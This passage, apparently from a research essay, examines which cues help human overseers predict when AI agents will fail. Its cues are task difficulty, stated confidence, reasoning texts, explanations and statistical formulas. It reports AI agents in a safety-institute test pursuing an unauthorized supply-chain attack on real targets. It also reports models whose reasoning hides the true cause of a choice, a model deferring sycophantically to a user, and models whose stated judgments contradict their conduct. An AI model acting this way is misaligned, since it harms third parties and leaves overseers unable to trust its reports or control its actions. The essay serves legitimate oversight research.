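Recent evidence on difficulty as a cue is mixed. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence for it in *SciPredict*. They wrote 405 questions about the outcomes of recently published experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, and gave them to 15 language models and to experts in the relevant subfields. The models answered 14 to 26 percent correctly, and the experts about 20 percent. The experts also rated how difficult each question was and whether anyone could answer it without running the experiment.

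The experts' own accuracy rose from about 5 percent on the questions they rated least answerable to about 80 percent on those they rated most answerable. Although the models' ratings of themselves were of little use, their accuracy also rose with the experts' ratings, probably because the difficulty lay in the experiments. If an outcome doesn't follow from known principles, neither a chemist nor a language model can work it out. An overseer without the experts' training might not be able to tell which questions are answerable.

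Difficulty was also a valid cue in *m2sv* (2026), a test of matching maps to street-level views that measured difficulty by how long people took. Both models compared lost the most accuracy on the hardest third of the problems, where Qwen3-VL-235B fell to chance and Gemini 3 Pro came close to it.

Human difficulty may be a weaker cue when a model reasons for longer. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used about 4,000 competition mathematics problems, each with a difficulty score based on the results of secondary-school students. They trained probes on the internal states of GPT-OSS-20B to predict whether the model would solve a problem before it began to answer. The difficulty that the probe predicted for the model correlated with human difficulty at about 0.65 at the lowest reasoning setting and about 0.45 at the highest. They conclude that human and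 model difficulty diverge as a model learns to use longer reasoning to solve problems that people find hard.

That conclusion is plausible, but these correlations involve the probe's predictions, not the model's actual results. The probes also became less accurate as reasoning increased, and their correlation with actual success rates fell from 0.58 to 0.40. A noisier probe would correlate less with human difficulty even if the true relationship hadn't changed, so the decline from 0.65 to 0.45 probably overstates the divergence. Still, the probe predicted the model's failures better than human difficulty did at every setting, so human difficulty was not the best available cue, although an overseer who can't see inside the model may have no better cue.

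Human difficulty fails most clearly as a cue on visual tasks. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people solved an average of 96.1 percent of 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6 percent. An overseer who expected GPT-5.5 to solve each puzzle because it looked easy would have been wrong about nine times out of ten. Models released since then may do better.

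The most recent study, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), tested 18 current models on 544 elementary questions and found that people and models had trouble with different things. Human and model accuracy correlated at −0.64 across 19 categories of question. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest categories for people and among the hardest for the models.

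The −0.64 comes from a selected set of questions, so it does not show the validity of human difficulty in ordinary work. The researchers kept a question only if at least one model in a test panel had failed it and reviewers considered it easy for people. This removed most of the cases in which human difficulty works as a cue, namely the easy questions that models always answer correctly and the hard ones that they get wrong. The human and model figures also come from overlapping but different sets of questions.

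The five best models still answered 96 to 98 percent of these questions correctly on a single attempt, so an overseer who assumed that such a model could handle an easy question would nearly always have been right. But she couldn't have used difficulty to predict which questions the model would get wrong. The models did no better on questions that all four human test-takers had solved (89 percent) than on those that only three had solved (93 percent), though this is a narrow range of difficulty.

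The same test suggests that one failure is a poor guide to whether a model will fail similar questions. Each question came in four versions that differed only in details such as names or layout. For the 12 best models, failing one version was only weakly related to failing another. Yet different models often failed the same version. In one set of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version and the other three versions caused few problems, although reviewers had judged all four to have the same logic. Another model's failure on a question may therefore be a better cue than how hard the question looks.

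These results suggest that human difficulty is more useful for comparing tasks of the same kind than tasks of different kinds. The positive results come from questions about experiments, map problems and competition mathematics, each considered separately. The worst result came from comparing logic with vision. ChatGPT 3.5 on school mathematics is an exception, because difficulty failed as a cue within a single subject. The engineer can probably give some weight to her sense that one migration is harder than another. She has much less reason to assume that an agent that handles hard migrations can also read customers' names from scanned forms.

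### When easy errors don't put people off

If people project difficulty onto AI, an AI that fails at easy tasks should lose more of their trust than one that fails at hard tasks. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 577 people and found no significant difference.

Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It made one, three or five errors, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex ones. The participants then saw eight new diagrams and bid for the chance to use the tool on each, knowing that a success would earn them $0.50. The bidding rules made it in their interest to bid what using the tool was worth to them. Average bids fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. But bids averaged $0.23 after errors on the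 simplest diagrams and $0.25 after errors on the most complex ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.161).

Difficulty may still have an effect. The estimated difference was about one cent, with a standard error of about one cent, so the data are compatible with a true difference of three cents. For comparison, two additional errors lowered bids by only two or three cents. The result is also compatible with Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, in which easy failures lowered forecasts by about five percentage points more than hard ones, a difference worth 2.5 cents when the prize is $0.50.

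Beliefs and bids may also respond differently. Participants' general expectations of how useful AI would be to them fell significantly more after easy errors than after hard ones (p = 0.036). In an exploratory analysis, only people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. Perhaps people who follow the subject already know that AI systems can fail at simple things. That would not contradict He and colleagues, since someone can know that a system has odd weaknesses without being able to predict its choices.

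Anthis and colleagues suggest that people care less about whether errors match their expectations than about whether they can see where the errors occur. The errors were easy to locate in the experiment because they all fell at one end of the scale. A participant who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams could bid less for those and more for complex ones, while a participant who saw the opposite pattern could do the reverse. The two participants' average bids over the eight diagrams might then be similar, even though difficulty strongly affected each bid. Comparing the bids for simple and complex diagrams separately would show whether this happened.

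If that explanation is right, people can stop assuming that what is hard for them is hard for a system when its errors follow a pattern they can recognize. Errors on the elementary questions in *Humanity's First Exam* had a much less recognizable pattern. When one of the better models failed any of the four versions of a question, it usually failed only one, and an overseer would have had little reason to suspect that version over the other three.

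## What the AI system says as a cue

An overseer who can't tell from a task where an agent is likely to fail may look at what the agent writes. Before the migration begins, the insurance firm's agent writes a two-page plan in a confident tone and rates its chance of success as high. If the engineer asks why it merged two records last month, it gives an explanation. She may also be able to read its reasoning, the text that many current models write before they answer or act.

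She would reasonably use all of this to judge a human colleague, because a colleague who has written two careful pages has usually thought about the job. But a language model can write two careful pages about almost anything in seconds, so the same signs may have a very different validity.

### Length and stated confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, measured as a probability that users normally don't see. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. For short answers, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

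In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, then estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model and questions | Model's own confidence | People's confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, multiple-choice exams | 0.75 | 0.59 |
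| PaLM2, multiple-choice exams | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had useful information about which of their answers were wrong but conveyed very little of it to readers. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions, and they could seldom rely on their own knowledge instead. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when readers chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33 percent of the time and the model was right 39 percent of the time.

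The models' advantage may be smaller in ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions that covered the range of model confidence fairly evenly. A model's confidence is usually high for most of its answers, so there is less variation in confidence to rank them by.

A second experiment, with 179 other people, tested which features of the text they relied on. The researchers had the models explain each answer in nine ways, combining three wordings ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") with three lengths. The explanation was long (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words) or missing, which left a statement of about nine words. Each question appeared about equally often in each version, whatever the model's real confidence, so wording and length had no validity in this experiment and any weight people gave them was a mistake.

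People trusted answers more when the wording was surer. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than bare statements. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the statistical evidence favored no real difference.

An experiment that sets a cue's validity to zero can't show whether people are wrong to use that cue elsewhere. There is little evidence on length when experimenters don't manipulate it, but what exists suggests that people may misread it. In the comparison of repeated runs described earlier, shorter reasoning went with higher accuracy on the same question, while participants in the PRISM dataset rated longer responses higher. If length works the same way in agents' plans, an engineer who is reassured by a long plan may be giving length a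 positive weight when it should be negative.

Stated confidence is more promising, because a developer can make it valid. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a system that words its explanations by the rule

wording = "not sure" if p ≤ θ₁, "somewhat sure" if θ₁ < p ≤ θ₂, "sure" if p > θ₂

where p is the model's own confidence and the θs are two thresholds. They went back to the second experiment and kept only the responses in which a participant had happened to see the wording that the rule would have chosen. In those responses, people separated right answers from wrong ones better than people in the first experiment had, and their confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy. The evidence for better separation was strong for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and moderate for PaLM2.

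Nobody had trained these participants to read the text differently. They already followed the wording closely, so their achievement rose when the wording's validity did. However, no one in the study used a system that worked this way. A user who discovered that the hedges were informative might follow them more closely, or might stop noticing phrases like "somewhat sure" after seeing them many times.

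In the same experiment, one line in the prompt was enough to make a model sound sure of a wrong answer, so a developer can easily make stated confidence useless. A model's rating of its own chances can also be uninformative without such an instruction, as it was for the scientific predictions in *SciPredict*. The models that Steyvers and colleagues tested are obsolete, so the figures in the middle column of the table need replacing. The firm can replace them with figures for its own agent by recording the agent's stated confidence for every job and correlating it with the outcomes.

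### Which sentence mattered

Written reasoning seems more informative than a confidence rating because an overseer can try to follow how the model reached its answer. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can do this. The researchers first had to identify which sentences of the reasoning actually influenced which later ones.

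1. They divided the reasoning into sentences and chose a target sentence.
2. They deleted one earlier sentence and left everything else in place.
3. They had the model write the target sentence again, always taking the most probable next word so that chance couldn't change the result.
4. A second language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were in meaning, from 0 to 10. A rating of 2 or lower meant that the target depended on the deleted sentence, and a rating of 8 or higher meant that it didn't. They left out the cases in between.

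In symbols, target sentence sₜ depends on earlier sentence s꜀ if and only if

M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) and M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s꜀) differ in meaning

where q is the question and M is the next sentence the model writes. The deleted sentence can't be the one just before the target, because the model would simply write it again. The researchers checked 200 of the automatic ratings by hand and agreed with all of them.

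This test of causal dependence uses a sentence from the model's own text as the cue. Levy and colleagues applied it to 15 grade-school arithmetic problems solved by two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, and turned the results into 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed the reasoning up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, only one of which the target depended on. As a hint, it also showed how the target would have begun without that sentence.

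Eighty people with university degrees took the test, with bonuses for high scores. They chose the right sentence 29 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. The best participant reached 48 percent. Having a scientific background, using AI often and thinking longer made no detectable difference.

Agreement between people was a poor sign that they were right. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence. These majority choices were correct 42 percent of the time according to the paper's abstract and 40 percent according to its main text. Since 42 percent of 25 is 10.5, only the second figure, which means ten correct choices, is possible. Guessing would give about six correct choices, and ten or more about 7 percent of the time.

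One question in the test concerns a man who runs three 60-meter sprints, three times a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that remark, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". Many readers would probably choose the earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 meters, but that sentence was unnecessary, presumably because the model could still read the distance in the problem itself.

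The method finds sentences that the model needed, but it can miss information that the model used if that information appeared in two places. Someone who picks the restatement has reasonably answered a slightly different question, about where the number came from. The target sentence can also change without changing the final answer, for example, if the model makes the same points in another order.

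Accuracy was 38 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 21 percent for Qwen3-32B. The Qwen3-32B figure is below chance, which suggests that people were drawn to certain wrong sentences and that the overall result depends a lot on which questions were in the test. If the share of correct answers varied between questions with a standard deviation of 25 points, which seems plausible given how often people agreed, the average over 50 questions would have a standard error of 3.5 points. The small lead over guessing might therefore disappear with a new set of questions.

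Levy and colleagues chose simple arithmetic, an odd stand-in for oversight, so that participants could follow the reasoning without special knowledge, and they expect similar results in other fields. But the models solved every problem, and the questions contained everything they needed, so much of the reasoning was dispensable. By contrast, an agent that counts 312 unmatched records may base the rest of its plan on that number, which appears nowhere in its instructions. A reader would probably find that dependence easier to spot. However, an agent's reasoning over a whole night could run to thousands of sentences, and nobody would mark four of them and supply a hint.

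The engineer also has a different criterion, which is whether the agent will delete records. A sentence in its reasoning about deleting unmatched records may be a valid cue to that, even if removing the sentence wouldn't change what the agent does. The study is a good reason to doubt her account of why the agent did something, but it didn't test whether reading the reasoning would help her predict what the agent does.

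### Explanations and altered inputs

Counterfactual simulatability is a measure of that kind of help. An observer sees a question and a model's answer to it, and then predicts the model's answer to an altered version of the question. The observer does this with and without the model's explanation of its first answer. If the explanation reveals what the model responds to, the predictions should improve. The simplest measure is the difference between the two accuracies. Because an observer who already does well has little room to improve, researchers sometimes divide by that room:

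normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, the gain is 9 points and the normalized gain is 9/30, or 30 percent.

Researchers published several such measurements in 2026. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) reported results for both human and AI predictors. The other studies used only AI predictors. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), they predicted how 18 models would classify people described by a short list of attributes, for example as having heart disease or not. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) used questions about a text passage. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) studied unexpected behavior in realistic conversations,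 most of them from real users.

| Study | Predictors | Effect of the explanation on predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hong and Roth, January | 28 people | Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% |
| Hong and Roth, January | Two AI judges | About +30 points for the weaker judge, +15 for the stronger |
| Mayne and colleagues | Five AI models | +3.8 to +10.8 points (normalized gain 11% to 37%) |
| Hong and Roth, June | One AI model | +2.8 to +4.5 points for explanations written after the answer, +18 to +24 for reasoning written before it |
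| Karvonen and colleagues, ordinary models | Five AI models | No gain |
| Karvonen and colleagues, models trained to explain themselves | Five AI models | Weaker predictors improved, stronger ones got worse |

The human result is the most relevant to overseers but the least impressive. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a follow-up, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose by two percentage points, or 14 predictions out of 700, which could well be chance. But their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. That increase closed 65 percent of the gap to the top of the scale, while the gain in accuracy closed 5 percent of the gap to a perfect score. Some of the extra confidence may have come from considering the question a second time.

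Accuracy varied widely by type of follow-up. When the follow-up changed a word such as "all" to "some", people were right more than 80 percent of the time with or without the explanation, often because they assumed that the model would repeat its first answer. When the follow-up reversed an assumption behind the original question, they were right only 36 percent of the time without the explanation and 40 percent with it, both below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

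Participants also wrote down their reasons. The AI system's explanations helped when they stated a criterion that the follow-up tested directly, but could mislead when they were persuasive and irrelevant to the follow-up. One participant read that mail carriers' work is less dangerous than some other jobs and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, but this inference was a poor guide to its answer.

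AI judges gained many times more from explanations than people did in the same study, but they are a poor substitute for people. On the questions that both answered, the AI judge made the same yes-or-no prediction as the human only about 60 percent of the time. People always had to guess, but the AI judges could refuse, and Hong and Roth recorded how often they guessed. If refusals counted as errors, part of the AI judges' gain may have come from guessing more often once they had an explanation.

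### Why the results differ

The largest disagreement is between Mayne and colleagues, who found gains for all 18 models, and Karvonen and colleagues, who found none for ordinary explanations. Their different tasks could explain much of this. Mayne and colleagues took real records from public datasets and paired those that differed in at most two attributes. A patient's description has about nine attributes, so an explanation that mentions two or three of them will often include one that differs.

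Karvonen and colleagues looked for behavior that nobody would expect. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min), and in 26 of 30 responses it gave the wrong range for the numbers the function returns. When an AI agent investigating the error renamed the parameters a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. Few readers would guess that the names caused the error, and the model's own explanation may be no more accurate than a reader's guess.

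The visible reasoning can also leave out the cause of a choice. Asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, Qwen3-8B chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. The show was first on the list, and when the investigating agent moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. An overseer who believed the reasoning would have expected the model to keep choosing the show after the list was reordered.

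How much an explanation helps also depends on how well the predictor does without it. With Gemma-3-27B as the target, Claude Opus 4.8 reached an AUROC of 0.81 from the conversation alone, so an explanation has to be quite good to improve on that. Karvonen and colleagues found that the specially trained models' explanations were confident and specific but often wrong, and that they misled the stronger predictors. A bad explanation does less harm to a weak predictor, which can still get some useful hints from it.

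Much of an explanation's value may come from what it reveals about the task rather than about the model that wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the normalized gain fell only from 35.9 to 31.7 percent. It fell for every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, so the models' own explanations did seem to add some information about themselves, but explanations from unrelated models provided most of the benefit.

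Hong and Roth found the same in June with reasoning text. Reasoning from a Llama model improved predictions of that model's answers by 24 points and of two other models' answers by an average of 18 points. In one of their examples, the reasoning already includes the fact that the passage doesn't mention the office the follow-up question is about. Anyone who reads this can then predict that a competent model will decline to answer. A records manager who knows the database would gain less from such an explanation than a newcomer would.

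These results don't show how much current explanations would help a human overseer. The 28 volunteers predicted an old model's answers to general-knowledge questions, which is very different from predicting an agent's actions in a database. It would be a mistake to assume that human overseers would gain as much as AI predictors did, especially since explanations raised people's confidence far more than their accuracy.

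Explanations can mislead predictors even where they help on average. Mayne and colleagues counted an explanation as highly misleading if it led all five predictors to the wrong answer. About 15 percent of explanations from the smallest model met this definition, compared with 6 to 9 percent for the larger commercial models. In a driving dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue toward four men and spared four women, and its explanation was that it preferred not to take active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved, contrary to that explanation.

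The engineer can avoid this mistake by treating the agent's explanation as a hypothesis. If the explanation for merging two records is that their birth dates matched, she can change one of the dates in a copy of the database and run the job again.

### Training models to be easier to predict

Developers can also try to make what the AI says a better cue. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that helped an AI predictor predict their answers to altered inputs. In the main test, they planted a hint in the question, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favors one answer. The predictor read the model's reasoning and judged whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The model lost reward if its reasoning omitted the hint's influence or wrongly claimed that the hint had influenced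 its answer.

They scored the predictor by

√(share of influenced answers it caught × share of uninfluenced answers it cleared)

which is zero for a predictor that never raises an alarm. Training raised the score by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions with the model gpt-oss-120b. On one set, the share of influenced answers that the predictor caught rose from 12 to 87 percent, with false alarms on fewer than 3 percent of the others. Telling a model to reason openly achieved much less.

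The training aimed to make the influence visible, not to remove it. In one example, a user says she ate the last donut after her husband had said he would have it in the morning, and adds that she doesn't think it was a big deal. The model agreed with her both before and after training. Before training, it reasoned as if it were making an ordinary moral judgment. After training, it first concluded in its reasoning that she had behaved badly, then explicitly deferred to her opinion. An overseer who read the later reasoning could predict that the model would judge her more harshly if she left out her opinion.

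Besides the planted hints, Hase and Potts wrote more general variations, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most, and kept those where the model's answer differed from the one the predictor would have given. Training improved predictions of these surprising answers by only about two points, and on two of the four sets, even that gain came from answers that had become easier to predict without the reasoning. Training also raised the score for hints that argue against an answer only from 53 to 57 percent, compared with a rise from 34 to 72 percent for hints in favor of one.

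Karvonen and colleagues had more success with a narrower question. They trained two models to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change their behavior. The models improved substantially on new conversations, including ones from a different source, and did about as well as Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversation. A different model trained on the same data predicted the behavior just as well as the model itself, so the training had evidently taught facts about a system's behavior without drawing on any inside knowledge. This result is in some tension with the small advantage for self-explanations that Mayne and colleagues found, and nobody yet has a firm explanation for the difference.

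Both training studies used only AI predictors. Reasoning that openly mentions a hint would probably also help people because it is easy to understand, but an overseer would still have to find the mention and believe it.

### Stated judgment and conduct

An overseer might skip the explanations and ask the system directly whether a harmful act would be acceptable. People who call an act wrong are usually less likely to commit it, and an overseer may naturally expect the same of an AI system.

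What a model says may not predict what it does. In the driving dilemma, GPT-5.2 stated a preference for inaction, then went against that preference when the men and the women swapped places. In the evidence experiment, models could identify the more reliable source and still ignore it when choosing between claims. A model can also respond differently to a question about an act than to a task in which the act would be useful, because the two are different inputs.

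In July 2026, staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that AI agents in a routine cybersecurity test had directed potentially harmful activity at real people and organizations. The test gave the agents open internet access and ran with some safety filters off. In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why one of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had pursued an unauthorized supply-chain attack (an attack through software that other people rely on). Because the conditions were permissive, the incident is a poor guide to how often such conduct occurs in ordinary use. But an overseer preparing a similar test can't assume that a model that condemns attacks when asked will refrain from carrying one out.

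Stated judgment could still be a valid cue if a system disapproves more often in the cases where it will hold back. The insurance firm can check this by asking its agent before each job whether deleting unmatched records would be acceptable, then comparing the answers with what the agent does overnight. If the agent answers no before all hundred jobs and deletes records in thirty of them, the answer has no validity, because it doesn't distinguish those thirty jobs from the rest.

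## Building a formula to compare with the overseer

In the two-cue example, the engineer's achievement was 0.28. This seemingly low figure could be close to the best anyone can do with her cues, or a simple formula might easily beat it. The firm can find out by giving a formula the same cues for the same jobs and comparing its achievement with hers.

### Five formulas, from cheapest to dearest

The simplest formula is the base rate. If the agent has failed on 30 percent of its past jobs, the forecast is 30 percent for every job. The firm needs only a count of past outcomes and no cues. Risky and safe jobs get the same forecast, but any overseer who states probabilities should have to beat it, and some won't. The engineer in the skill-score example had an achievement of 0.37 and still did worse than the base rate, because her forecasts were too high and too widely spread.

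A formula can also rank jobs by a single cue, such as the number of unchecked steps. To know which cue is best, the firm needs enough outcomes or good evidence from elsewhere. A single-cue formula is the right comparison when one cue is much more valid than the others. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study in which 43 loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which 30 of 60 companies would go bankrupt within three years. On average, the officers classified 74 percent of the companies correctly. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80 percent correctly, and only nine officers did better. For a fair test, someone has to choose the cue before seeing the outcomes used in the test. With a hundred jobs, the best of 20 worthless cues will typically correlate with failure at about 0.2 by chance.

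An equal-weight formula adds up several standardized cues, each with a plus sign if higher values go with more failures and a minus sign if they go with fewer. Someone must know which cues matter and what sign each should have, but no outcome data are required, so the formula suits a firm that has just started using an agent or has seen too few failures to estimate weights. A crude example from Dawes predicts marital happiness by subtracting how often a couple argues from how often they make love. Only two of 30 happy couples argued more often than they made love, but all 12 unhappy couples did. In a second study, with 27 people, the difference correlated at 0.40 with rated happiness, although neither count was a significant predictor alone.

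A model of the judge is fitted to the engineer's own predictions, a method called bootstrapping. Making the predictions takes her several hours, but the model again requires no outcomes, so it is useful when outcomes are slow to appear, as when a corrupted record goes unnoticed for a year. It shows how well she would predict if she applied her policy with perfect consistency, but it also reproduces the mistakes in that policy.

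A regression fitted to outcomes is the formula that needs the most data. Dawes says it takes 15 to 20 cases per cue before the regression's weights predict new cases better than equal weights do. The firm's hundred jobs would therefore support five or six cues, and 20 cues would take 300 to 400 jobs. When a firm has that much data, a regression is usually the strongest formula to compare with the overseer.

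### The scores in the two-cue example

Because the example's two cues are uncorrelated, with validities of 0.1 for human difficulty and 0.7 for unchecked steps, a formula that gives them the weights w₁ and w₂ has an achievement of

(0.1w₁ + 0.7w₂) / √(w₁² + w₂²)

| Predictor | Weights | Calculation | Achievement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | None | The forecast never varies | None |
| Engineer | 0.7 and 0.3, applied inconsistently | 0.52 × 0.71 × 0.76 | 0.28 |
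| Model of the engineer | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.28 / 0.76 | 0.37 |
| Equal weights | 1 and 1 | 0.8 / 1.41 | 0.57 |
| Unchecked steps alone | 0 and 1 | 0.7 / 1 | 0.70 |
| Regression fitted to outcomes | 0.1 and 0.7 | 0.50 / 0.71 | 0.71 |

The engineer's figure assumes that C is zero, and the regression's figure assumes that the firm has enough data to find the true weights. Unchecked steps alone do almost as well as the regression, because human difficulty adds so little. When two cues are uncorrelated, adding the weaker one with equal weight helps only if its validity is at least 41 percent of the stronger one's, which would be 0.29 here. Human difficulty's validity is only 0.10, so equal weights do worse than unchecked steps alone. But they protect a firm that doesn't know which cue is better from relying only on human difficulty.

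The model's lead over the engineer disappears once C reaches about 0.19. Even if C is lower, a hundred jobs would usually be too few to detect the lead, and the firm would need a little over 200 for an even chance of a statistically significant difference. A hundred jobs would be enough to clearly detect the larger gap between the engineer and the equal-weight formula.

To compare forecasts by Brier score or skill, the firm has to turn the formula's sum into a probability. If failure rates average 30 percent with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best forecast from the equal-weight formula is 30 + 0.57 × 20 × z, where z is the standardized sum. A job whose sum is one standard deviation above average gets a forecast of 41 percent. These forecasts have a skill of 0.32. The firm needs some outcomes to estimate the 0.57, although it didn't need any to choose the weights.

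### A fair contest

Meehl's ground rules, which Dawes and colleagues restate, require that the formula and the judge use the same information and that the formula not benefit from chance patterns in the data used to fit it. The firm can fit the formula to 80 jobs, test it on the other 20, and rotate until every job has been in the test set once. Picking the best cue or dropping weak ones counts as fitting, so the firm has to do it using only the 80 jobs. Trying all five formulas and reporting the winner is also fitting, so the firm should choose in advance which formula it will mainly compare with the overseer. An equal-weight formula needs no split if someone fixed the cues and signs before looking at the outcomes.

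The rule about information is harder to follow, because the engineer reads the agent's whole plan while the formula gets only coded cues. The result is clear if the formula predicts better even though she has all of its information and more, but if she predicts better, the formula might have beaten her with the same extra facts. In one of the medical studies that favored doctors, an intensive-care doctor predicted better than the APACHE-II scoring system. According to Dawes and colleagues, its successor, APACHE-III, later predicted survival to hospital discharge better than doctors' judgments did.

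The firm could run two rounds. In one, the engineer sees only the coded cues, which tests how well she combines them. In the other, she reads everything and rates the plan, and the formula gets her rating as another cue.

The overseer and the formula must also predict every job. Grove and Meehl excluded comparisons in which clinicians could reserve judgment but the formula had to predict every case, because skipping hard cases makes a predictor look more accurate.

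### Why equal weights do well

Suppose one person combines two cues as X + 2Y and another as 2X + Y. They disagree about which cue matters more, yet their totals correlate at 0.80 when the cues are uncorrelated and at 0.93 when the cues correlate at 0.5. Moderately wrong weights therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, which is called the flat maximum. Fitted weights also contain sampling error and equal weights don't, so equal weights can predict more accurately when there are few cases.

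Dawes gives the achievement of an equal-weight formula with M cues as

(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_M) / √(M + M(M − 1)r̄)

where the rs in the numerator are the validities and r̄ is the average correlation between cues. A worthless cue increases the denominator and adds nothing to the numerator. Two of them, uncorrelated with everything else, would lower the example's 0.57 to 0.40. A wrong sign does more harm. Reversing human difficulty gives 0.42, and reversing unchecked steps gives −0.42, which ranks the jobs roughly backwards.

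The formula still depends on human knowledge for choosing and coding the cues. Dawes thinks people are good at this but bad at combining cues. Each cue also has to affect the prediction in the same direction, whatever the values of the others. If long instructions help on complex jobs and hurt on simple ones, neither a positive nor a negative weight on instruction length will work for both.

Choosing the right sign for each cue is a bigger problem for AI systems than it was for Dawes's subjects. Most people know that good students tend to keep getting good grades, but far fewer would guess that longer reasoning can go with lower accuracy. Where it does, giving length a positive weight would make the formula worse. A firm should check its signs against at least a small set of outcomes before relying on equal weights.

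Dawes compared the different kinds of formula in five studies. In the first, 29 clinical psychologists used 11 personality-test scores to judge whether 861 patients were neurotic or psychotic. In the next two, 80 students at Illinois and 41 at Oregon predicted the grades of the same 90 graduate students from ten measures. The fourth used an admissions committee's judgments of graduate students and the ratings faculty later gave them. In the fifth, people learned to estimate values that an experimenter had assigned to ellipses. For the formulas with random weights, Dawes and his colleague Corrigan fixed the sign of each weight and drew its size at random, 10,000 times per study.

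| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases | Regression, same cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychiatric diagnosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
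| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

Equal weights beat the average judge and the average model of a judge in all five studies. Random weights did about as well as the models, or better, in four of the five, so the judges' weights seem to have contained little useful knowledge beyond their signs. The engineer's weights in the two-cue example are even worse. Formulas with random positive weights would score 0.51 on average in that example, and about three in four would beat the model of the engineer.

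The regression results depend on the amount of data. With 861 patients and 11 scores, regression clearly beat equal weights and was just as accurate on new cases. With 90 students and ten measures, its correlation fell from 0.69 to 0.57 on new cases, slightly below that of equal weights. The faculty ratings are the weakest evidence in the table. Because the committee had changed its rating scale, its correlation of 0.19 comes from only 23 students, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.24 to 0.56.

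### The historical record

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that Burgess's count of favorable facts did at least as well as the psychiatrists in the 1928 parole study. One psychiatrist was correct for 85 percent of the men expected to succeed and 30 percent of those expected to fail. Another was correct for 80 and 51 percent. The count was correct for 86 and 51 percent, and it gave a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists left many undecided. Grove and Meehl's account differs slightly. In it, the psychiatrists did a little better than the count at predicting success and far worse at predicting failure.

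By 1954, Meehl could find about 20 comparisons of clinicians with formulas. The formula did as well or better in all but one, and a reanalysis showed that he should have scored that one as a tie. Wittman's scale for electroshock therapy, whose weights were educated guesses, predicted the right outcome category for about 81 percent of 343 patients, compared with 45 percent for the psychiatric staff. The results were closer in a 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin. College counselors predicted freshman grades after an interview, with access to personality and interest tests and an eight-page personal record. An equation using only an aptitude score and the high school record did about equally well for women and explained 8 percent more of the variance for men.

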